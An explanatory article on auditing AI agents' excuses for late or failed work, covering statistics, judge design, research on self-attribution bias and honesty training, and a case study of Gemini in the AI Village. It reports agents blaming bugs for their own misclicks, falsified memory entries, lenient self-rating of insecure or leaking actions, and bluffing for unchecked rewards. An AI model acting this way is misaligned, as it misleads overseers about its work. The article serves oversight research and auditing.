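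A success can mislead too. One of Luan and colleagues' tasks asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The original run failed because the agents couldn't get the weather records. In a rerun, the agents gave the accepted answer, 30%, but said they had relied on general historical patterns, so the obstacle was still there.

Runs can evidently split early without the split deciding the outcome, so the first difference between a late log and an on-time one may not explain the delay. Mehta found that in 69% of the tasks on which one model's runs diverged, they split at the second step. But Lee found no measurable difference between successful and failed runs in how closely they kept to the usual tools during the first half of a task.

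### Calculating the odds for the late report

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result counts against an excuse. It is the probability of the result if the excuse is wrong, divided by its probability if the excuse is right. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose that if the excuse is right, the agent would still miss its deadline in 20% of weeks without time-outs, because other things sometimes go wrong. If the excuse is wrong, the agent would miss the deadline in 60% of those weeks. The auditor might take the 60% from Fridays with time-outs, since the rate should stay the same without time-outs if they make no difference.

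Then the agent is late on one Friday without a time-out:

likelihood ratio = 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3

To turn this ratio into a probability, the auditor needs prior odds, which express how likely the excuse seemed to be wrong before this Friday. If it seemed equally likely to be right or wrong, the prior odds are 1 to 1. Multiplying them by 3 gives odds of 3 to 1 against the excuse, which is a 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75% probability that it is wrong. An on-time report would have had a ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, which would have lowered that probability from 50% to 33%.

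Now suppose the agent is late on three of five such Fridays. There are ten ways to choose which three are late, so the probabilities are:

- if the excuse is wrong: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.3456
- if the excuse is right: 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 0.0512

The likelihood ratio is 0.3456 ÷ 0.0512 = 6.75, and 6.75 ÷ 7.75 is 87%. The auditor can get the same ratio by multiplying 3 for each late report and 0.5 for each on-time one, since 3 × 3 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.75. The other possible results, starting again from even odds, are:

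| Late reports in five quick weeks | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the excuse is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.19 | 16% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 53% |
| 3 | 6.75 | 87% |
| 4 | 40.5 | 98% |
| 5 | 243 | 99.6% |

Two late reports out of five tell the auditor almost nothing, even after more than a month of waiting.

The prior odds also matter. If the excuse looked 80% likely to be right based on the original log, the odds that it's wrong start at 1 to 4. Three late reports in five raise the probability that it's wrong to only 63%.

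### How much the assumed rates matter

The auditor rarely knows the two rates well. Here is the same result, three late reports in five and even prior odds, under different assumptions:

| Late if the excuse is right | Late if the excuse is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the excuse is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 42.7 | 98% |
| 20% | 60% | 6.75 | 87% |
| 30% | 60% | 2.6 | 72% |
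| 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 20% | 40% | 4.5 | 82% |
| 20% | 80% | 4.0 | 80% |

The result depends most on how often the agent would be late if the excuse were right. Raising that rate from 10% to 30% takes the case against the excuse from nearly conclusive to fairly weak, so the rate is worth estimating from other evidence, such as the agent's record on similar reports that don't use the data service. In the last row, assuming a higher rate of lateness if the excuse is wrong weakens the case against it, because an agent that was going to be late in 80% of weeks should have been late about four times, and three is a little low.

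The auditor should choose the rates before looking at the results and report a range. Here, "between 72% and 98%" reflects the uncertainty better than 87% alone, and it may still be enough to decide, for example, whether to delete a lesson from memory.

### Episodes that share a memory

The calculation treats the five Fridays as independent, meaning one late report doesn't affect the chance of another. An agent with memory can break this assumption. Suppose it stores the lesson "Check every chart against last month's before filing" after a late report on the first quick Friday. It reads this lesson every week, spends an hour on the extra check, and is late on the next four Fridays too.

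If the lesson caused the last four late reports, they would have happened whether or not the original excuse was right, so they aren't evidence about it. Only the first late report counts, and the probability that the excuse is wrong is still 75%. Treating all five reports as independent evidence would mean multiplying five ratios of 3 to get 243, which would make the excuse look almost certainly wrong.

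Usually the dependence is only partial. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent observations a group of related ones is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of episodes and r is the correlation between them, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Five Fridays count as 2.5 independent observations if the correlation is 0.25, and as 1.7 if it is 0.5. As a rough correction, the auditor can shrink the likelihood ratio by the same proportion on a logarithmic scale, which means taking the square root of 6.75 in the first case and the cube root in the second. The ratio becomes 2.6 or 1.9, and the probability falls from 87% to 72% or 65%.

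Nobody is likely to know the correlation for one agent that files one report a week, so it's better to prevent the problem. In a test environment, the auditor can start every episode from the same saved copy of the memory. Lee's comparison relies on this kind of separation, since the runs shared no state. With a live agent, the auditor can at least use the memory field in each week's record to avoid counting consecutive weeks under the same lesson as separate evidence. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) similarly recommends averaging repeated attempts at the same task first, instead of pooling them with attempts at other tasks as if they were all independent.

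Episodes can also stop matching when the agent acts on a lesson. If it now requests its figures on Thursday, a late report on Friday no longer tests what happens when a Friday request goes through quickly.

### Changes of model or prompt

A new model or prompt can make the agent more punctual however the data service performs. The simplest remedy is to compare quick and slow Fridays only within the same version of the agent. Another is to rerun a fixed set of old tasks after each update to see whether the agent's usual failure rate has changed.

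Small changes in wording can matter too. Researchers at Princeton report that agents cope well with genuine technical faults, but that some are much more sensitive than others to rephrased instructions. *ReplayRCA* reports a smaller effect on a different task, in which GPT-6 Luna had to find the decisive mistake in a failed run. It chose the same step 71% of the time with a reworded prompt and 74% of the time when the original prompt was run again, so the rewording made little difference beyond ordinary variation.

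A company can update a model it runs on its own servers without the operator knowing. *ReplayRCA* notes that users can pin open-weight models to one version but can't pin others. The Princeton group recommends retesting agents at regular intervals to catch unnoticed declines.

These checks need enough runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on a set of programming tasks and found that an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which one run of each task they counted. An improvement of two or three points after an upgrade could be due to chance alone.

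### False alarms when testing many excuses

An operator with many agents may test hundreds of excuses, and some true ones will fail the check by chance. The previous section suggested a limit of one late report in five quick Fridays. If an agent's excuse is true but the agent still has a 20% chance of being late each week, it will exceed that limit 26% of the time. Allowing two late reports reduces these false alarms to about 6%. However, if agents with wrong excuses are late 60% of the time, the looser limit catches only 68% of wrong excuses instead of 91%.

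Suppose the operator tests 100 excuses, of which 80 are right. Even with the looser limit, about 5 right excuses and 14 wrong ones will fail the test, so roughly a quarter of the excuses that fail will be right.

Researchers who make many comparisons usually require stronger evidence for each one. *ReplayRCA* compared 13 models in all 78 possible pairs. The best and worst scores were 19 points apart, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. An auditor checking a single excuse has the same problem if they keep splitting the Fridays by workload, time of day or type of chart until one comparison goes against the agent.

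Retesting a failed excuse is often more practical than setting a stricter limit. If the operator retests every failed excuse on five new Fridays, a true excuse has about a 0.3% chance of failing both tests. Wrong excuses would fail both about 47% of the time, so more of them would be accepted than after a single test. Five more Fridays also take more than a month, which may be too long to leave a harmful lesson in memory but is reasonable before replacing a data service.

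## Choosing the judge and deciding how its verdicts are used

When the results from later Fridays are in, someone has to decide whether the excuse held up. The operator has five candidates, which differ in what they can decide and what they cost:

| Judge | Good at | Bad at | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, in the same session | Clarifying what its excuse meant | Deciding whether the excuse was true | Almost nothing |
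| A fresh session of the same model | Extracting claims and finding passages in a log | Noticing mistakes that the model makes every time | A dollar or two for a long log |
| A different model | The same tasks, and noticing some of the first model's mistakes | Noticing mistakes that both models make | A dollar or two for a long log |
| A program | Establishing whether and when an event happened | Deciding whether the event mattered, unless someone has written a rule for it | Time to set up, then almost nothing |
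| A person | Ambiguous wording, disputed cases and costly decisions | Reading hundreds of long logs | The most per case |

### Asking the agent about its own work

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason not to ask the agent at the end of its session whether its excuse is right, even though that is the easiest option. Ten models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5, rated identical actions in different formats. The baseline format presented the action in a user's message in a new conversation, while the other formats presented it as something the model had just done and had the model rate it in the same reply or the next one.

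The actions came from several settings. In one, models wrote fixes for real software issues and rated whether the fixes were correct. In another, comments planted in the code led models to introduce security holes, and they then rated the risk or decided whether to approve the change. Others involved phishing emails and a simulated company whose confidential documents the model could leak.

All ten models showed the bias, though not in every setting. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve an insecure change when the change appeared as its own. Automated tests established which software fixes worked. In the baseline format, a model had a 99% chance of rating a random working fix above a random failing one. That fell to 92% when the model rated its own fix in the next reply, and to 89% when it did so in the same reply. Ratings rose mostly for fixes that didn't work. In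 the leak simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a disclosure 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own.

The bias was much weaker, and often absent, when another model had written the code, even if the code appeared where the model's own work would be. But in the computer-use scenarios, ratings shifted even though the researchers had supplied the actions. The bias also mostly disappeared in a new conversation, where telling the model that it had written the code typically moved its ratings by less than half a point. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce it.

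Khullar and colleagues studied ratings of risk and correctness in short exchanges, not how leniently an agent judges its own excuses. Still, moving the log to a new conversation is an easy precaution. The operator should also leave out who did the work, because the experiment on actor-observer asymmetry found that this information can shift blame.

Starting a new conversation doesn't remove a bias the model learned in training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a model, fine-tuned on synthetic documents, that was lenient toward outputs that cheat the training reward, even when the researchers presented them as another AI's work. If an operator suspects such a bias, a different model is the better judge.

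### Judges that repeat what they read

Even an independent judge may repeat the excuse. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated a supply chain of six agents, each of which completed one step and filed a report. In half the episodes, one of the first five steps contained a planted fault, such as a missing record. A separate model, acting as auditor, had to name the step where the fault began. An agent's report could include a line naming the step that agent suspected.

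When the agents ran on GPT-4.1 Mini and none of them suspected the right step, the auditor found it in only 4.1% of episodes, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five steps. The auditor found the right step in 60.3% of the same episodes when it read the original documents instead of the reports, so its ability wasn't the main problem. Deleting only the line with the suspected step raised its accuracy to 45.2%. More capable auditors had the same weakness. Without the line, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 5% to 28%, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 13.5% to 52.5%.

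The auditor also rarely raised a concern of its own. In 7,996 episodes with no fault and no complaint from any agent, it accused nobody. When an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34% of episodes with one set of agents and 63% with the other.

"The report is late because the data service timed out" is the same kind of line. A judge who reads it first may go through the log looking for a time-out, find one, and stop. But an excuse can also be a useful clue. When the agents had suspected the right step, deleting the line lowered the auditor's accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. The net effect therefore depends on how often the suspicions are wrong:

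net gain = (share wrong × gain when wrong) − (share right × loss when right)

Hiding the line gains 41.2 points when the suspicion is wrong and loses 14.7 when it is right, so it is a net benefit once more than about 26% of the suspicions are wrong. The threshold is nearly the same, 25%, for the agents that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. In a second simulation, of software delivery, hiding the line caused no measurable loss.

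An auditor can avoid most of this trade-off by having the judge read the log twice. The judge first reads it without seeing the excuse and lists what took up the agent's time. On the second reading, the judge compares that list with the excuse. Arslan similarly recommends storing observations and conclusions in separate fields so that an operator can hide the conclusions from the auditor.

### A bias that came from position in the chain

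Arslan also tested whether agents excuse their own side, and the initial results suggested that they do. When each of the six agents belonged to a different company, those running on GPT-4.1 Mini identified the source of a fault 37.2% of the time if another company was responsible, but only 6.1% if their own was. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 63.8% and 18.5%.

This was an effect of position. With six companies, an agent whose company introduced the fault is always the one at the faulty step. It finds the fault in the material that reaches it, so it assumes the fault began earlier. Agents further down the chain have no such reason to misjudge where the fault began.

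In some episodes, one company owned all six steps, so no agent had another company to blame. One step after the fault, accuracy in these episodes still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending only on where the fault was. Ownership didn't explain the difference, because results at matching positions were nearly the same with one company as with three (97.7% and 97.6% at one position, 16.4% and 17.3% at another).

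An audit of excuses needs the same control. The reporting agent sees the time-out as an error message from outside, while each rebuild of the chart looks like a successful step, so any model in its position might blame the data service. To check, the auditor can show several fresh sessions exactly what the agent could see when it wrote its excuse, without saying whose work it was, and ask what made the report late. If they blame the service as often as the agent does, the auditor need not assume that the agent was protecting itself. The excuse could still be wrong, because the same information may mislead them all.

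### How well models find the cause of a failure

Judging an excuse is easier if the judge can find the real cause, but models are not yet reliable at finding it. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the best model working from plain logs, GPT-5.1, was only 18% accurate. The paper also describes a system that turns each log into a structured list of steps, runs defined checks on them (such as whether an action matches the purpose stated just before it), and then picks the decisive error. Its accuracy at finding the faulty step ranged from 25% to 78% on failures of automatically generated agent systems, but only 22% to 34% on failures of hand-built ones.

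Long logs are a particular problem because a judge tends to settle on the first plausible cause. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, collected 50 failed runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens and had people label the first error that mattered. They scored judges with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises when a judge finds more of the true causes and names fewer false ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.47 after one pass and 0.61 after three more rounds in which the researchers told it to challenge its answer and look for evidence it hadn't read. When they only asked it to reconsider, it scored 0.48. For GPT-5.5, however, either approach raised the score from 0.36 to 0.57.

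One of their results bears on excuses that blame the environment. Some of the 50 runs had failed because of defects in the test setup, such as a service that broke down. Opus 4.8 found only 5% of these defects after one pass and 50% after a second, and made no false accusations either time. A judge that reads a long log only once may therefore reject a true excuse because it missed the supporting evidence.

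Further searching doesn't help with short logs. On a set of logs with a median length of 2,400 tokens, it lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy from 52% to 44%, probably because the judge had little left to read and the repeated prompts led it to change its answers.

Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. On logs of about 100,000 tokens, a single pass by Opus 4.8 cost $1.59 per log and scored 0.48. Four rounds of searching cost $3.43 and scored 0.54, while a vote among four different models cost $4.73 and scored 0.43. Correlated errors help explain this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine model judges and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. The previous section's formula for related episodes gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, so a unanimous panel can still be mistaken.

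### Judges that learn shortcuts

A judge can score well on a benchmark without having checked anything. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (October 2026), Xu and Gao examined three benchmarks in which a judge must identify the step or agent that caused a failure. One of them includes 311 runs of a text-game agent, each with an error planted at one step. GPT-4.1 found the right step in 59% of these runs. A simple classifier that looked at the words in one step at a time, and so could not compare steps, found it in all 311.

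Another giveaway in the runs was that the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error. Two open models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's labels scored between 99.7% and 100%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, those scores fell by 31 to 99 points, while untrained judges' scores fell by at most 9 points.

On another benchmark, a word classifier and GPT-4.1 tied at 50%. The classifier did better on planted errors (66% against 48%) but much worse on naturally occurring failures (20% against 55%). On the third benchmark, blaming every agent scored about as well as GPT-4.1 on a lenient measure, but it gave exactly the right set of agents in only 1.5% of cases, compared with 21% for GPT-4.1.

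An operator who tests a judge on planted time-outs should therefore also test it on real late reports whose causes are known. Comparing the judge with a crude rule, such as "always blame the chart," is also useful. If the rule scores as well, the judge's score is no evidence that the judge reads the log properly.

### Dividing the work

These results suggest giving each judge only the part it does well:

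1. **A program establishes the events.** It reads from the log when each request started and ended, how often the agent rebuilt the chart, and when the report arrived. It also applies the rules, fixed in advance, for what counts as a quick Friday and a late report.
2. **A model extracts the claims.** It turns the closing message into the four-part claim described earlier and quotes the words it relied on. A program checks that the quotation is really in the message.
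3. **Another model reads the log without the excuse.** It lists what delayed the report, with the step for each item. For a long log, the operator should tell it to keep looking after its first answer.
4. **A program compares the results with the prediction.** It counts late reports on quick and slow Fridays and calculates the likelihood ratio. If the model in step 3 found a cause that the excuse omits, the case goes to a person.
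5. **A person reviews a random sample and every disputed case.** They also review any verdict that would lead to a costly decision, such as replacing the data service.

The random sample matters because a person who sees only disputed cases will never find errors that all the models agree on. The sample also needs to be reasonably large, because even if a person checks 50 verdicts and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

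Human judges also need well-designed questions. When Arslan had a person check a sample of the simulated cases, only 70% passed as unambiguous, short of the planned 90%. The question had combined whether the stated fact was clear with whether it mattered. When a follow-up asked about these separately, the fact was clear in every case, but its importance was debatable in half. Someone reviewing the late report should likewise answer "Did the service time out?" and "Did that make the report late?" separately.

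Two people should judge some of the same cases independently, so that the operator can measure how often they agree. The raw percentage can be misleading. Suppose that each reviewer calls 80% of excuses supported and 20% contradicted. They would agree on 68% of cases by chance alone (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 84%, the usual correction gives:

agreement beyond chance = (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

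This is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The operator should clarify the rules before using these reviewers' verdicts to grade a model. The same calculation can also measure agreement between a model and a person.

### Acting on a verdict

The most direct use of a verdict is to correct the agent's memory. If later Fridays contradict "The data service is unreliable on Fridays," the operator can delete the lesson or replace it with the evidence, such as "Late on four of five Fridays when the service was quick." An untested lesson can stay, with a note that it is unconfirmed. Deleting a lesson is easy to undo, so it doesn't require much certainty.

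If the excuse is supported, the operator should repair the tool. If it is contradicted, the tool may still need repair. For example, the data service may time out often enough to be worth fixing even if it never made a report late.

An operator can also use an agent's record to decide how much to trust its next excuse. Suppose the agent has blamed a tool in ten tested cases and was wrong in four. A common cautious estimate adds one imaginary correct excuse and one imaginary wrong one, which gives (4 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or a 42% chance that the next such excuse is wrong. The auditor can use this as the starting point for the calculation in the previous section. The record should cover only one kind of excuse and one version of the agent. Even an agent with a poor record will sometimes report a real outage, so the program should check the log every time.

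### Rewarding excuses that pass

The verdicts could also be used to train the agent, by rewarding excuses that pass the audit. No published study appears to have done this, so we can only reason about its effects. The agent could learn to give vague excuses, such as "Conditions were difficult," that no later episode can contradict. It could also learn to make its excuses come true, for example by filing late whenever the data service times out, even on Fridays when it could have met the deadline.

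The closest evidence comes from *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), which rewarded a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, for consistency between its explanations and its behavior. The model wrote a rule for how it handles a type of request, such as requests for hate speech, and separately answered requests of that type. A jury of model judges scored whether the answers followed the rule. The researchers could then train the explanations to fit the behavior or the behavior to fit the explanations.

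Training the explanations worked well once the researchers added safeguards. Another model used the rules to write new requests that Llama should refuse, and Llama refused 36% of them before training and 92% afterward. Without safeguards, models often drifted toward claiming to follow the principle "be safe" in every situation, which was consistent with almost anything they did. The safeguards included prompts that asked for specific conditions and a jury whose members held different ethical views, since such jurors tend to disagree about a vague rule.

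Training the behavior, by contrast, cut the success rate of harmful requests in a standard safety test from 15% to 0.5%, but made the rules no better at predicting what the model would do. Pres and colleagues also note that a model could satisfy the basic objective by claiming to refuse everything and then doing so, and they added a separate reward to prevent this. Such a claim is close to a self-fulfilling excuse. Changing the behavior to match the words is often desirable for safety rules, but for the late report it would mean that the agent got worse at coping with time-outs.

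The training data also needs cases on both sides of a rule. A second model, Qwen3-8B, rarely refused anything, so a vague rule scored as well as a precise one. Training on an excuse about time-outs would require both quick and slow Fridays, and a company may not have enough of either.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) rewarded two small models for mentioning an inserted phrase only if it had changed their answer. The correlation between how much the phrase influenced the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. The explanations also became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the phrase, which lowers the risk of a wrong mention but gives the reader less context. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions but only weakly, if at all, to a different kind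 of inserted phrase. Training a model to be honest when it blames time-outs may therefore not make it more honest when it blames unclear instructions.

### Paying for claims that nobody can check

The size of the reward also matters. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied models that had to say whether a program was correct or buggy. A model that answered "buggy" also had to give an input on which the program should fail, and it earned a reward *r* if the program did fail on it. The answer "correct" earned a reward *b* without any check, so a model that bluffed by calling a buggy program correct always earned *b*.

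If a model's examples work with probability *p*, then trying to show the bug earns *p* × *r* on average. This beats the bluff when:

*p* × *r* > *b*

One of the models started with *p* = 0.735, so *r* had to be at least 1.36 times *b*. Across seven experimental conditions, no run that started above this threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. Honesty collapsed in runs that started well below it. But when the reward for finding bugs was so large that *p* × *r* was three times *b*, two models called only 45% and 52% of the correct programs correct.

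By analogy, an agent rewarded for excuses that no log can confirm will probably learn to give them. An agent rewarded too much for admitting mistakes may learn to blame its own work on the chart when the data service was at fault. Untestable excuses should therefore earn no reward, and the operator should watch for false admissions as well as false excuses.

Leaving excuses out of the reward doesn't keep them stable either. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles and rewarded only correct solutions. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. An operator who retrains an agent should measure its honesty about failure again, even if its success rate hasn't changed.

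### Training models to confess

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described a way to reward honesty separately from success. After its main answer, the model writes a confession about whether it misbehaved, and the confession earns a reward only for honesty. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, four of the researchers compare this to an "anonymous tip line" that rewards the model for turning itself in and lets it keep the reward for the original task. They expect confessions to be harder to game than ordinary rewards, but it is still their hypothesis that training will make confessions fully honest.

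*Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that models given confession training rarely failed to confess misbehavior. It cautions that this training could affect performance, because it changes the weights the model uses for its normal work. The paper's own method uses a small add-on for honest reporting, which is switched off while the model does its task.

A confession is still a statement by the model about its own work, usually in the same conversation, where Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias. Models can also confess to things that aren't true. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model that had no hidden goal but "confessed" to specific ones, such as maximizing engagement and collecting data. The details of its confessions depended largely on the question.

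Confession training also targets misbehavior, which a model may be able to recognize from its own actions, but the cause of a missed deadline is harder to know. The reporting agent could honestly confess that it spent too long on the chart and be wrong about whether that made the report late. An operator who collects confessions should record them as stated reasons and test them against later Fridays, just like excuses.

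## A worked case: an agent that blamed software bugs for its own misclicks

The reporting agent is hypothetical, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, has been giving similar excuses in public since 2025. It takes part in the AI Village, an experiment in which agents use computers to pursue open-ended goals such as running a shop or playing chess. It has blamed many of its failures on software bugs, and the experiment's staff have traced most of the supposed bugs to its own misclicks. Nobody applied the five-step audit at the time, but enough of the record is public to compare each excuse's predictions with what happened later and assign it one of the four verdicts.

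### The Village and its logs

AI Digest, a nonprofit project that tracks what AI systems can do, started the Village in April 2025 with four agents. Each agent has its own Linux computer, a Google account, and access to the internet and a group chat. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that an agent takes one action at a time, such as clicking a pair of coordinates, and then receives a new screenshot. After every 40 actions, the software prompts it to write down what it wants to remember. The agent reads these notes in later sessions and shortens them when they get too long. The notes carry over when staff set a new goal, usually every week, so an excuse from one week can still guide the agent's work months later.

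Researchers can apply for the logs in AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, which contains about 1.14 million steps of computer use with screenshots, 123,000 chat messages, 165,000 memory entries, and a dated list of changes to the agents' prompts and tools. These records cover most of what an auditor needs. For example, if an agent writes that a button didn't respond, the auditor can look at where it clicked. AI Digest advises researchers to treat an agent's account of its work as a claim and to check it against the screenshots.

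### The shop that wouldn't open

On June 26, 2025, staff told four agents to open online merchandise shops and compete for the most profit. Two weeks later, Gemini published a plea for help. It blamed "a fundamentally broken environment" rather than any lack of strategy or effort (Carrigan, 2026, *Why we need a machine sociology #5*), and added, "I cannot create a product, and I cannot contact the administrators" (Carrigan, *The coming deluge of desperate messages from trapped LLMs*).

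Gemini blamed a lasting external obstacle. If this excuse was right, Gemini should have been unable to list anything until someone repaired its computer. The other three agents sold 40 items between them, but that is only weak evidence against the excuse, because each agent has its own computer and Gemini's could have been the only faulty one.

Staff stepped in the next day and concluded that a bug wasn't the problem. Gemini had been misusing a tool that finds a button's position on the screen, so it was clicking in the wrong places. It later wrote its own account of the competition, to which staff added corrections, in AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*. Its claims need separate verdicts:

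| Gemini's claim | Staff's account | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox's password manager blocked the sign-up form | The password manager wasn't at fault | Contradicted |
| A broken environment kept it from creating a product | The "bugs" were mostly misclicks and wrongly filled fields; its shop was up about a week before the plea, and it uploaded a T-shirt with five days to spare | Contradicted |
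| It couldn't contact the administrators | It had emailed the help desk and ignored the reply | Contradicted |
| Its terminal broke | The software connecting it to the terminal did have a fault at one point | Not yet tested |

The terminal gets a different verdict because the fault was real, but nobody has shown when it happened or whether it cost Gemini any sales. (Gemini finished last, with four orders and a profit of $22.)

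The conclusion about the broken environment is also open to some doubt. Staff restarted the computer on the day they explained the misclicks, and Gemini uploaded its T-shirt at about that time. If the restart had fixed a hidden fault, the result would have looked the same. The evidence for misclicks is therefore what staff observed, together with the bug reports that Gemini kept making for months afterward on unrelated websites.

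Gemini may have had some reason to expect bugs. The week before the competition, it reported that its clicks didn't register and its typing froze. According to AI Digest's *Holiday*, it turned off a graphics setting in Firefox and the problem went away. Changing a graphics setting wouldn't fix misclicks, so this account supports the excuse that time. But a language model wrote the account, and public summaries by such models are not very reliable.

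The summary of the competition, AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, shows why. It was written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and states that Gemini never listed a product. Gemini had said this itself, but its four orders contradict the claim. AI Digest warns that the models writing these summaries can't see inside the computer sessions, so they depend heavily on what the agents say in chat. Arslan's simulated auditor had the same weakness. Much of the public evidence on the later episodes comes from such summaries, and their details deserve less trust than the staff's corrections.

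### Corrections that didn't last

Other agents besides Gemini also mistook their own errors for bugs. AI Digest's timeline describes the agents doing so in the summer and again in October. In the first week of September, Adam Binksmith, who directs the Village, told all the agents that almost every bug they had reported was a misclick or a misunderstanding. AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges* quotes his advice to have "a very strong prior on operator error."

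The agents were supposed to be holding debates that week, but they kept cataloging and retesting bugs. They couldn't reproduce 48% of them. Claude Opus 4.1 took this as strong support for Binksmith, but it is weaker evidence than that, because a fault that comes and goes may not show up in a retest. An agent that repeats the same misclick will also "reproduce" a bug that doesn't exist, so the other 52% weren't necessarily real.

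By December, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, were compiling an "Atlas of Friction," a catalog of supposed faults with names like "The Dock Trap." On December 9, day 252 of the Village, Binksmith again told the agents that they usually caused such problems themselves, and that these two were especially prone to misreading their mistakes. In a reply quoted in AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted that the failures were probably its own errors and resolved to stop documenting them. According to *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by two outside observers, Kozobarich and Horwitz, Gemini 2.5 Pro titled its memory entry about the event "The Great Misinterpretation" and described the failures it had named as "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes."

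Here the agent admits an error and promises a fix, so the diagnosis and the promise need separate checks. The diagnosis was probably right for most of the catalog, but one difficulty that week may have been real. Gemini spent two and a half days trying to receive one file by email, shared links and other routes, until Gemini 3 Pro sent it in 24 pieces through the chat.

The promise lasted about a week. The next goal was a chess tournament on the website Lichess, and on its last day Gemini asked the help desk about "game-breaking bugs" that it said kept it from playing. Staff suggested that it work around the problem, but Gemini withdrew. Pillay (2026), writing in *TIME*, also describes the exchange with the help desk.

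If bugs had made play impossible, the other agents should have been stuck too. AI Digest's *Compete against each other in an online chess tournament* reports that others did also fail when they tried to move by clicking on the board. Claude Opus 4.5 went 28 sessions in a row without making a move that way. It then switched to the site's API, which lets a program send moves directly, and ended with 91 moves. Most of the other agents switched too.

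This contradicts the excuse that bugs made it impossible to take part. It doesn't show whether the board on the web page had a bug, because the API bypasses the page. The summary attributes the failures to wrong coordinates and misread positions, which is plausible given the history. But another agent's 28 failed sessions would also fit a page that really was hard to use, so the narrower claim of a bug in the board has not yet been tested.

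Gemini's response to the evidence was more of a problem than its original excuse. Gemini called Opus's 91 moves a monument to "the platform's complete collapse," apparently because Opus had made them through the API. By then, Gemini treated both other agents' failures on the site and their successes as confirmation of its theory, so a claim that had started out testable had become untestable.

### What memory and other agents did to the story

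In December, Gemini 3 Pro didn't take Binksmith's word and asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the bugs. This was a good idea because a person is unlikely to make the same misclicks. The volunteer couldn't reproduce them. Kozobarich and Horwitz report that Gemini 3 Pro then recorded in its memory that it had debunked the bugs through its own rigorous testing, and that it left out Binksmith's correction.

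The agent's memory entry recorded the right conclusion but misdescribed what had happened. Someone who read only the entry would think the agent had doubted its own bug reports, when it had doubted the person who corrected them. That difference affects how far to trust the agent's next report. An auditor can find the error only by comparing the entry with the messages it was based on.

Agents in the Village also tend to drop doubts and qualifications when they condense their memories, according to Kozobarich's essay on the experiment, *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

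The bug stories also spread to other agents. Kozobarich and Horwitz watched Claude models, which they consider the steadiest in the Village, gradually stop attempting tasks because the Gemini models had convinced them that the environment was broken. Some agents came to believe that staff were gaslighting them. Tekofsky, a staff member, reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that Gemini 2.5 Pro's claims led other agents to doubt their own computers.

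This weakens one of the tests described earlier, which was to check whether other agents also failed. That test is useful when the agents have worked independently. In a shared chat, five agents who agree that a website is broken may be repeating one agent's report, and some may not have tried the website.

A group of agents can also disbelieve a true excuse. During a game with hidden saboteurs, an agent known as Claude Code had a technical failure and the others voted it out. A staff member confirmed the next day that the failure was real. According to Kozobarich, the agents let their vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues."

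### The hostile adversary

By June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro was blaming an intelligent adversary that it said was working through its computer. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes a manifesto in which Gemini logged "irrefutable proof" of this adversary. On June 22, staff asked all the other agents to help Gemini, and AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) gives an AI-written account of what followed.

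Gemini complained that something was blocking its network. At first it treated everything as support for this. When a web search for firewall tools returned normal results, it concluded that its wording had slipped past the adversary's keyword filter.

The theory that the network was blocked could be tested, though, because a blocked network would make ordinary downloads fail. The other agents persuaded Gemini to try two commands before it touched the firewall. One requested data over the internet and the other simulated installing software. Both worked. GPT-5.4 also opened the download page for the program that Gemini had been trying to install. Gemini formally withdrew its theory nine minutes into the intervention, by the staff's count.

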